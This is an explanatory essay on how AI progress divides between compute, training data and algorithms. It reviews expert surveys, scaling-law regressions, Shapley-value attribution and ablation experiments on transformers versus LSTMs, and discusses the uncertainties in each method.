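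AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) included five questions that each described an imaginary past decade with less of one input, such as funding or training data. Each question ended, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Respondents received three of the five at random. The results below come from this survey and from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which repeated the questions with a new sample.

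| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Answers in 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | It "had fallen by only a factor of 5", instead of 20 | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Algorithms | "half as much progress in AI algorithms" | 59 | 50% | 50% |
| Training data | Half the effort went into "increasing the size and availability of training datasets" | 71 | 40% | 50% |
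| Funding | "half as much funding" for universities and companies | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | "only half as much researcher effort" | 71 | 30% | 25% |

Halving means different things in different rows. The hardware question roughly halves the fall in computing costs on a logarithmic scale (log 5 ÷ log 20 is 0.54), which would make computing four times as expensive as it really was. The algorithms question similarly halves the rate at which insights arrive. But the questions about funding and researchers halve the amount in every year and leave its growth rate unchanged.

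Halving an input can have a much smaller effect than halving its growth. Suppose funding grew 100-fold over the decade at a steady rate. With half as much money every year, it would still grow 100-fold, and the field would be about a year and a half behind. If the growth were halved on a logarithmic scale, funding would grow only 10-fold, and the field would end the decade five years behind. Funding and researcher effort may have low medians partly because the survey questions about them described smaller reductions.

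The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals, although only some of them received these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardware again had the greatest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithms had the least. Algorithms had tied for first place in 2016. The drop could reflect the success since then of large language models, which many people credited to scale. But only 59 people answered the algorithms question in 2016, so its rank that year could easily have been a few places too high or too low.

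Grace and her colleagues thought that the fairly even answers counted against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), leaves this argument out. The argument was weak, because when respondents are asked to imagine losing different amounts of each cause, their answers can be fairly even although the causes are very unequal.

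The 2023 answers also predate the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a guide to its methods, but it had not published a newer survey round by January 2026. Other groups still survey experts regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one panel's latest results, for April and May 2026, but they concern the speed of future progress and its effects on society.

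### Why the losses add up to more than 100%

The five medians add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022. They can total more than 100% because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, hardware and datasets, so anyone imagining half the funding also imagines less of the other inputs. Researchers devise the algorithms, and as Brundage pointed out, faster hardware lets them run more experiments. The medians also come from different groups of people, because nobody answered all five questions.

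Even without overlap, the total depends on how people measure progress. Suppose hardware and algorithms each improve 20-fold over a decade, for a combined 400-fold improvement in AI. If one of them improved only 5-fold instead, the combined improvement would be 100-fold.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Loss as a simple proportion | Loss on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 20-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold | none | none |
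| Slower hardware | 5-fold | 20-fold | 100-fold | 75% | 23% |
| Slower algorithms | 20-fold | 5-fold | 100-fold | 75% | 23% |

The two losses add up to 150% on one scale and 46% on the other. Two researchers who agreed completely about the history could therefore give different answers, one using the first scale and answering 75%, the other using the second and answering 23%. AI Impacts left the choice of scale to respondents, telling them to think of progress "as you naturally conceive of it".

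This means the answers cannot be converted into log shares. If causes are independent and progress is logarithmic, halving a cause removes half of its log share, so the losses from halving each cause separately can total at most 50%. In 2016 the median answers for hardware and algorithms alone totaled 100%. Either many respondents were not thinking on a logarithmic scale, or they thought each input was of little use without the other.

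### Answers of 0% and 100%

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that answers in the 2023 survey varied widely for every input. They also found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the questions.

Answers at either extreme are hard to believe. An answer of 0% to the hardware question means that researchers would have achieved just as much if computing had been four times as expensive. If the answer to the question about researchers is 100%, then a field of 500 people instead of 1,000 would have made no progress in the ten years from AlexNet to ChatGPT.

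Some respondents may have read the question backwards and given the percentage of progress that would remain, not the percentage that would be lost. Someone who expected a 20% loss would then have answered 80%. If enough people did this, they would have pulled the medians towards 50%, whatever respondents believed. Several of the medians are at or near 50%, but nobody knows how many people made this mistake.

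Some respondents may simply like round, confident numbers. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues asked experts for the chances of four near-term events, such as the arrival of self-driving cars, and 41 of the 157 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%.

The sample answers in the questionnaire may also have influenced respondents. The version AI Impacts used in 2022 gave sample answers of 75% and 20% for hardware, 50% and 20% for researcher effort, and only 20% for the other three inputs. Hardware had the highest sample answer and also the highest median response. But researcher effort had the second-highest sample answer and the lowest median, so the sample answers cannot explain the whole ranking.

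### What researchers could know about causes

Researchers know their own field well, but nobody has seen a decade of AI research with slower hardware or half the staff, so they never learn whether their answers about what would have happened are right. Answers given without such feedback tend to depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

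Still, the surveys are good evidence of what researchers had in mind. More than a third of respondents in 2012 picked each of hardware, data and neural networks, so the field had not overlooked them. The 2016 and 2022 medians also suggest that most researchers thought algorithms and data mattered a good deal, and did not see progress as a by-product of cheaper chips. If respondents misread the question in a way that pulled their answers towards 50%, the evidence from 2016 and 2022 would be weaker, but this could not have affected which options respondents ticked in 2012.

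The surveys show much less about causes that researchers overlooked, because respondents mostly chose from prewritten lists. None of the lists had a separate entry for human feedback or for the computation a model uses when it runs. AI Impacts kept the same five inputs in its October 2023 survey, almost a year after ChatGPT had made human feedback well known, so that it could compare the answers with earlier ones. Respondents could count such methods under algorithms, but their answers would not show whether they had thought of them.

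About a third of the researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed chose the option for methods "currently completely unknown". Of the survey answers, this came closest to measuring how much researchers expected to be surprised. The transformer, which did not exist in 2012, supports their choice only if it counts as a new method rather than one more kind of neural network.

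## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute, data and algorithms

Statistical estimates use data from models that developers actually built, whereas the surveys asked researchers to imagine a hypothetical decade. If a 2023 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters and amount of training text, something other than scale has improved. With enough models of different sizes and dates, a regression can estimate how much of the improvement is associated with scale and how much with the date.

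### A scaling law with a time trend

The method begins with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in 20 would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having only N parameters and only D training tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

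Ho and colleagues added time to this formula by replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is the reference year. As before, a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

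To estimate these rates, the researchers collected more than 400 language models from some 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had the required date, parameter count, dataset size and score on one of three standard collections of text. Their training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper, so that a few large studies would not dominate.

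The researchers also compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Their preferred version drops E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, and allows A and B to differ between the three collections. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the scores of the models left out.

### From a halving time to a 22,000-fold gain

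A regression does not estimate a and b directly. It estimates the products αa and βb, and dividing these by α and β gives the rates. With the values in the March 2024 preprint,

a + b = 0.004 ÷ 0.068 + 0.036 ÷ 0.040 ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96

so the halving time is ln 2 ÷ 0.96, or between eight and nine months. Nearly all of the measured progress is in b, which means that newer models learn more from each token. But neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one comes out higher the other comes out lower, and only their sum is fairly stable.

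The conference paper that Ho and colleagues published later in 2024 kept the preprint's estimate of about eight months but replaced its 95% interval of 5 to 14 months with a wider 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. The preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3, so much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which formula is right.

At the pooled estimate of one halving every 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, or a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Training compute doubled about every six months over the same period. Ho and colleagues round this to a million-fold increase, though exactly nine years of such doublings gives about 260,000-fold. The table shows the algorithms' log share at each end of the published interval, assuming million-fold growth in compute.

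| Halving time | Gain from algorithms in nine years | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 30-fold | 20% |
| 7.5 months | 22,000-fold | 42% |
| 2 months | 2 × 10¹⁶-fold | 73% |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues also doubt such short halving times. Even the middle row is an extrapolation. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute.

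If the middle row is right, a forecaster in 2014 who predicted compute perfectly but held algorithms constant would have missed 42% of the growth in effective compute. The 2013 study by Katja Grace that Brundage cited had already implied that algorithms' share was between a third and a half, based on several areas of computing. A forecaster who applied that range to language models would have been about right.

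The same regression puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6 in the published paper, up from an earlier estimate of about 7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. A gain of 9.6 is 23% of the log gain from algorithms and a little under 10% of the growth in effective compute. These percentages exclude any compute that developers bought because the transformer made good use of it.

### Dividing credit between causes that work together

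A log share divides the growth in effective compute. To divide the improvement in the models' performance, Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value, which is the average described earlier of each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors. Suppose an old model scores 0 on a test and a new one scores 100. The old model would have scored 40 with more compute alone, 10 with better algorithms alone, and 100 with both.

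| Order in which the causes arrive | Points from compute | Points from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 40 | 60 |
| Algorithms, then compute | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 65 | 35 |

The Shapley shares are therefore 65% and 35%. For any number of causes n, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of causes that does not include i, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the performance with only those causes in place. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i, which is one half for each row of the example. The second bracket is the performance i adds when the causes in S are already in place. The sum covers every possible S.

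*Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal credit, a cause that never makes a difference gets none, and when several problems are combined into one, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the separate problems. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) covers a broader class of rules that relax the first two conditions and so divide the credit differently.

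In the example, compute and algorithms add a total of 50 points separately and another 50 only in combination. The Shapley value splits the second 50 equally, but no experiment could show that half of it came from compute. Someone who gives unequal weights to the two orders in which compute and algorithms can be added can defend any share for compute between 40% and 90%.

The shares also depend on how we divide the causes. If neither compute nor algorithms helps at all without the other, each gets 50% of the credit. If we then split compute into "more parameters" and "more data", and all three causes are necessary, each gets a third. Compute's combined share rises to 67%, although what happened is the same.

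### Shares for language and for images

Ho and colleagues applied the method to pairs of language models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had already done the same for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which fitted a similar formula to more than a hundred models. The table gives one long comparison from each study: from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, using the published version of Ho and colleagues' paper, and from AlexNet to ViT-e, a large transformer for images.

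| Comparison | Larger models or more compute | More data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 43.6% | 14.8% | 41.6% |

For language models, training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the first two columns add up to the share from compute scaling, about 76%. Across all the pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of progress to compute scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They describe the individual percentages as illustrative because each comes from a single best-fitting set of values and has no uncertainty interval.

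The 24% and 42% figures for algorithms are compatible because they are shares of different quantities. The 24% comes from the Shapley calculation and is a share of the fall in perplexity, which is e^L, between two particular models, while the 42% log share is a share of the growth in effective compute over a period. A forecaster who left out algorithms would have made a smaller error in predicting GPT-3's perplexity than in predicting effective compute, even if both predictions came from the same regression.

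For images, algorithms account for 25 to 70% of the improvement, depending on the pair, compute for 30 to 55%, and data for the rest. The estimated halving time is nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), close to the result for language. Erdil and Besiroglu found almost the same shares when they measured accuracy in log odds instead.

In both fields the algorithms' share is smaller for later models. In vision it falls from 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50, an early successor, to 34% between ResNet-50 and ViT-e. In language it falls from 44% for the first pair of models to between 5 and 13% for comparisons starting with a 2018 transformer. Ho and colleagues think this is because compute grew faster in the later years, since they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018. Leaving out algorithms would then have been a more serious mistake in a forecast covering the early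 2010s than in one covering 2018 to 2021.

The studies disagree about what kind of algorithmic progress occurred. In the vision estimates, nearly all of it made better use of compute, and its effect on how much models learned from their data was too small to distinguish from zero, whereas in the language estimates nearly all of it made better use of data. The two formulas divide compute and data differently, which may partly explain the disagreement. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to trust the total for algorithms more than its breakdown.

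Erdil and Besiroglu also showed why they preferred a fitted formula to the simpler method used by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold drop, or a halving every 16 months, but the result of this method depends heavily on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months, or about three weeks. Early networks could reach an easy target with a little more compute, but might never have reached a hard one with any practical amount, so nearly all the progress towards the hard target seems to come from algorithms.

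### What else the time trend includes

These regressions all estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement left over after accounting for scale, much as economists measure technology by the growth left over after counting workers and machines. The estimate therefore also includes anything else that improved steadily over the years.

Better training text is the most important example, and some of its benefit can come from uncounted compute. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on, so the result looks like a gain of more than 30-fold from algorithms.

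Newer language models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a word, which lowers their loss. In a rough calculation, Ho and colleagues found that this could reduce the loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as all the algorithmic progress they measured. Better algorithms are partly why models can handle longer texts, so it would be wrong to subtract the whole amount from that progress. Differences in how researchers prepared and scored the test texts add more noise, although Ho and colleagues think the measured improvement is too large for such differences to explain.

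Training compute also grew over time. If every model used exactly twice the compute of the previous year's models, a regression could not separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Real data contain some exceptions, such as small recent models, but hardly any very large early ones. Where data are missing, the estimates rely on the regression's assumptions about how loss changes with scale.

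Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C, and related it to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + q

The slope k is the effect of compute, and q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Their data include four models from each generation, trained with the same recipe, so differences within a generation should be due to compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that slope, q rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a yearly gain of

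e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates from single generations are 4-fold for Llama 2, 5-fold for the original Llama and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, with intervals that together run from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their approach separates compute from date when estimating the slope, but the final answer depends on twelve models from one company. Like the 2024 formula, it also assumes that a given improvement provides the same multiplier at every scale, which experiments can test more directly.

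### Differences between laboratories

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill showed that the 2024 formula can give a biased result, even when the average trend is correct, because it assumes that methods are equally good at every laboratory. Whitfill pointed out that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

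The bias could go in either direction. Suppose the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, because the same skilled engineers produce both. Both advantages improve their models, but the regression includes only the data, so it overestimates the effect of data, β, and underestimates algorithmic progress. Alternatively, a laboratory with better algorithms may not pay for a huge dataset because it can stay ahead without one. In that case the regression underestimates β and overestimates algorithmic progress.

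Whitfill tested the argument on simulated data, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the hidden quality of algorithms had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

There is some evidence about which error is more likely. In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed, β comes out at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' estimate was 0.04. Since b is βb divided by β, correcting β alone would make progress on the data side about nine times slower. Putting 0.37 into the preprint's calculation gives

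a + b = 0.004 ÷ 0.068 + 0.036 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.16

The halving time is then more than four years, and algorithms improve only 4-fold between 2014 and 2023. If compute increases a million-fold, the share of the combined gain that comes from algorithms, measured on a log scale, drops from 42% to 9%.

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the two values of β may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the models in their dataset, most of which used between about 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, scaling laws with very different exponents predict similar improvements. The correction also changes β without refitting the rest of the formula, so the 9% figure illustrates how sensitive the result is to one exponent and shouldn't replace the original figure. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho conceded that the objection is potentially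 "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own study.

### A wider estimate in 2026

The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Its tests measure how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles and other text, so they are poor measures of whether RLHF has made a model more helpful or reasoning training has made it better at mathematics. Its estimates of algorithms' share of progress therefore leave out most of the value of RLHF and reasoning training, which forecasters before 2021 failed to anticipate.

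Ho's best guess, in his February 2026 essay, is that software now improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after accounting for all training compute, including post-training. The 2024 result is equivalent to about 3-fold a year. The new figure covers more kinds of improvement and concerns general capabilities instead of loss on text, so the difference does not show how much progress has sped up. The new figure is also a judgment based on several studies, whereas the 2024 figure pools different formulas fitted to a single dataset. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend to it yet.

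| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, mostly from pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

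The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others are narrower. Ho finds it reassuring that different methods all point to a severalfold gain per year. However, the same small group of researchers produced all four rows, and most of the methods share the weaknesses described above. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that the agreement between three estimates with halving times of six to eight months is a coincidence, because they measure different things and two of them are misleading.

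Economists studying automated AI research face the same uncertainty. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. He used an estimate by Whitfill and others that algorithms accounted for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, and he allowed for a range of 31% to 71%.

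Ho's figures imply a similar spread. If compute grows 4-fold a year, doubling every six months, a 10-fold annual gain from software accounts for 62% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. A 2-fold gain accounts for 33% and a 50-fold gain for 74%. On any of these figures, a forecast that counted only compute would have missed at least a third of the growth.

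## Training experiments on the transformer, smaller improvements and data

A regression can use only the models that developers chose to build, but an experimenter can train the missing ones, such as a modern language model with a single component from 2017. In this method, called ablation, the experimenter changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much more training compute the altered model needs to reach the same score, which gives the component's compute-equivalent gain. Training dozens of altered models at frontier size would cost too much, so the main experiments on language models have used at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a millionth of what frontier models used in 2024.

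### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance constant in this way to get the 44-fold figure that Erdil and Besiroglu later criticised. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks on the same photographs, mostly with public code, and noted when each network first matched AlexNet's score. The compute used up to that point is

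FLOP per photograph × photographs per pass × passes through the data

GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes. EfficientNet, from 2019, used half as many operations per pass as AlexNet and needed 22 times fewer passes, so its total number of operations was 44 times lower. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement between AlexNet and EfficientNet.

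Training choices that have little to do with progress affect the measured gain. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment is during training, and lowering it smoothly instead of in steps often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient.

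These experiments compared whole networks, so they don't show how much each component contributed. Hernandez and Brown named five likely contributors but ran only a few ablations. When they removed one of the five, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers, the network did not learn at all. That result gives either no figure or an infinite one for batch normalisation's contribution, which suggests that components chosen to work together may not have separate values.

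They thought the figure of 44 could greatly understate progress in image recognition, because their measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to match AlexNet's accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody tried. They suggested that such advances, which first make an ability possible, could be worth a factor of 100 or more.

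Their few results for language were larger. The transformer matched the translation quality of a 2014 neural network with 61 times less compute, and matched Google's 2016 system with nine times less. Both older systems were LSTMs, so the transformer's large advantage over that design was already measurable when it appeared.

Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 25-fold gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for 20% of that increase. Most of the researchers they talked to were surprised that the efficiency gain was so high, which suggests that people in the field had been underestimating algorithmic progress, even compared with a measure that probably understates it.

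### Small improvements to language models

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a language model of 3.6 million parameters. They put older components back one at a time, retuned the learning rate for each version, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 200, so these were very weak models.

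| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each unit | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | The standard form | 1.09 |
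| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of these numbers. The researchers put four older components back into the model at once, which produced a "retro" transformer much like the 2017 original. The separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare replacing a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

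All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, came to the 7.9-fold gain described earlier. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three things they did not test: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That gives

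7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold statistical estimate.

One possible explanation is that the researchers overlooked many small improvements. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) checked his team's results against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest keeps the data and approximate model size constant. He estimated that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. For 2019 to 2023, the contest results imply a 6.8-fold gain, compared with the 2.9-fold gain his team predicted from its experiments.

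Gundlach thinks his team probably missed some innovations. But contestants also tune their entries to one small model and one target, and the contest's founder has said some of the changes are unlikely to work in larger models. Even if the contest's higher figure is right for small improvements in general, it closes only a small part of a 290-fold gap.

### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments discussed so far give each improvement a single multiplier. To find out whether the multiplier changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss L available for a given amount of compute C:

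L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

As in the earlier scaling law, the constant (here 1.9) is the minimum loss for any model, and a larger α means faster gains from scale.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same α, so six years of refinements hardly changed how well the design scales. The LSTM's is clearly lower. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the retro transformer's gives the compute an LSTM would need to keep up, which grows in proportion to

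C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067) ≈ C^1.33

When the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM therefore needs about 21 times as much to match it, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles. With these rounded values, the advantage is 6-fold or 7-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 29-fold at 10¹⁷ and about 1,400-fold at 1.3 × 10²². The last figure is the compute of notable models in 2023, according to the researchers' trend. A gain that changes with compute is called scale-dependent.

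The gain from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this division. It implied that a developer with 10 times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's research on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at similar rates. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the two rules, the correction gave only about a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the formula still holds at 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain there would be more than 40-fold.

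They combined these results to estimate the total gain at 2023 levels of compute.

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and small refinements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total, equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year, is 6.5 times smaller than the statistical estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other missing improvements or errors in their curves could explain the difference. Developers with the biggest budgets gained far more from the same published ideas than everyone else. For someone training models with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

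### Why the measured rate depends on the older model

If a developer froze its methods in 2018 and then quadrupled its compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM would still grow by nearly 60% a year, according to the fitted curves for the LSTM and the retro transformer. Someone comparing its models with LSTMs would record rapid algorithmic progress even though its methods had not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow along with the compute trend. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know how much methods will improve over the next year needs the second.

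*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues by the same reasoning that the statistical halving time of eight months is mostly an artefact. Its author, Steven Byrnes, thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, have together produced less than a 10-fold gain.

One reader disagreed that scale dependence would distort the regression's results. The regression uses data on many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. If the later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress over time. The objection is good in principle, but the reader conceded that date and compute are so closely linked in these data that the results are very noisy. The experiments show that much of the measured progress could have come from scaling up one invention,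 but they do not prove that it did.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest LSTMs in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending a curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute as any of them used. Anson Ho called this "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay with the 10-fold estimate of yearly software progress. The LSTM's disadvantage might grow more slowly or faster with scale beyond the range of the experiments than within it.

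Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's α and the transformer's 25% narrower or wider, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of their paper, in November 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the figure in the current version of November 2026. The statistical estimate of 22,000-fold lies inside the range, but so do totals more than 40 times smaller. The rough agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence for either.

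Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so with better settings the LSTM might scale better than it did in this comparison. However, the experiments may also have understated the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and an LSTM's limited memory is a greater handicap with longer texts.

Mixture-of-experts could also change the shares. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2-fold gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. With a 7-fold gain, the total in the table would be about 11,800-fold, and the transformer's log share would fall from 72% to 63%.

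The slopes are much better established than the multipliers. The difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is clear in the range the researchers tested, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the log gain in each of the 25% variations. The transformer's exact share is far less certain.

### Changing the data as well

Gundlach and colleagues tested every model on the same text collection, so they could not measure the effect of better training data. For that, they relied on a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Li's team claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new dataset.

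An experiment from September 2026 varied the data and the training recipe together. It used one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained filter had selected from the whole web. The researchers trained small models with every combination of recipe and dataset and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

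At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. Data made up about two thirds of the total when the two gains are added on a logarithmic scale. The gains overlapped, however, since multiplying them gives 44, but moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Gundlach's team gave most of the credit to a change of design, but their experiment covered different changes from this one, so the two results need not conflict.

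| | Gundlach and colleagues | September 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2012 to 2023 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Oldest design | LSTM | Transformer |
| Newest design | Transformer | Transformer |
| Training data | Same for all models | Different for each year |
| Measure | Loss on text | Benchmark scores |
| Compute | Small runs, extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |

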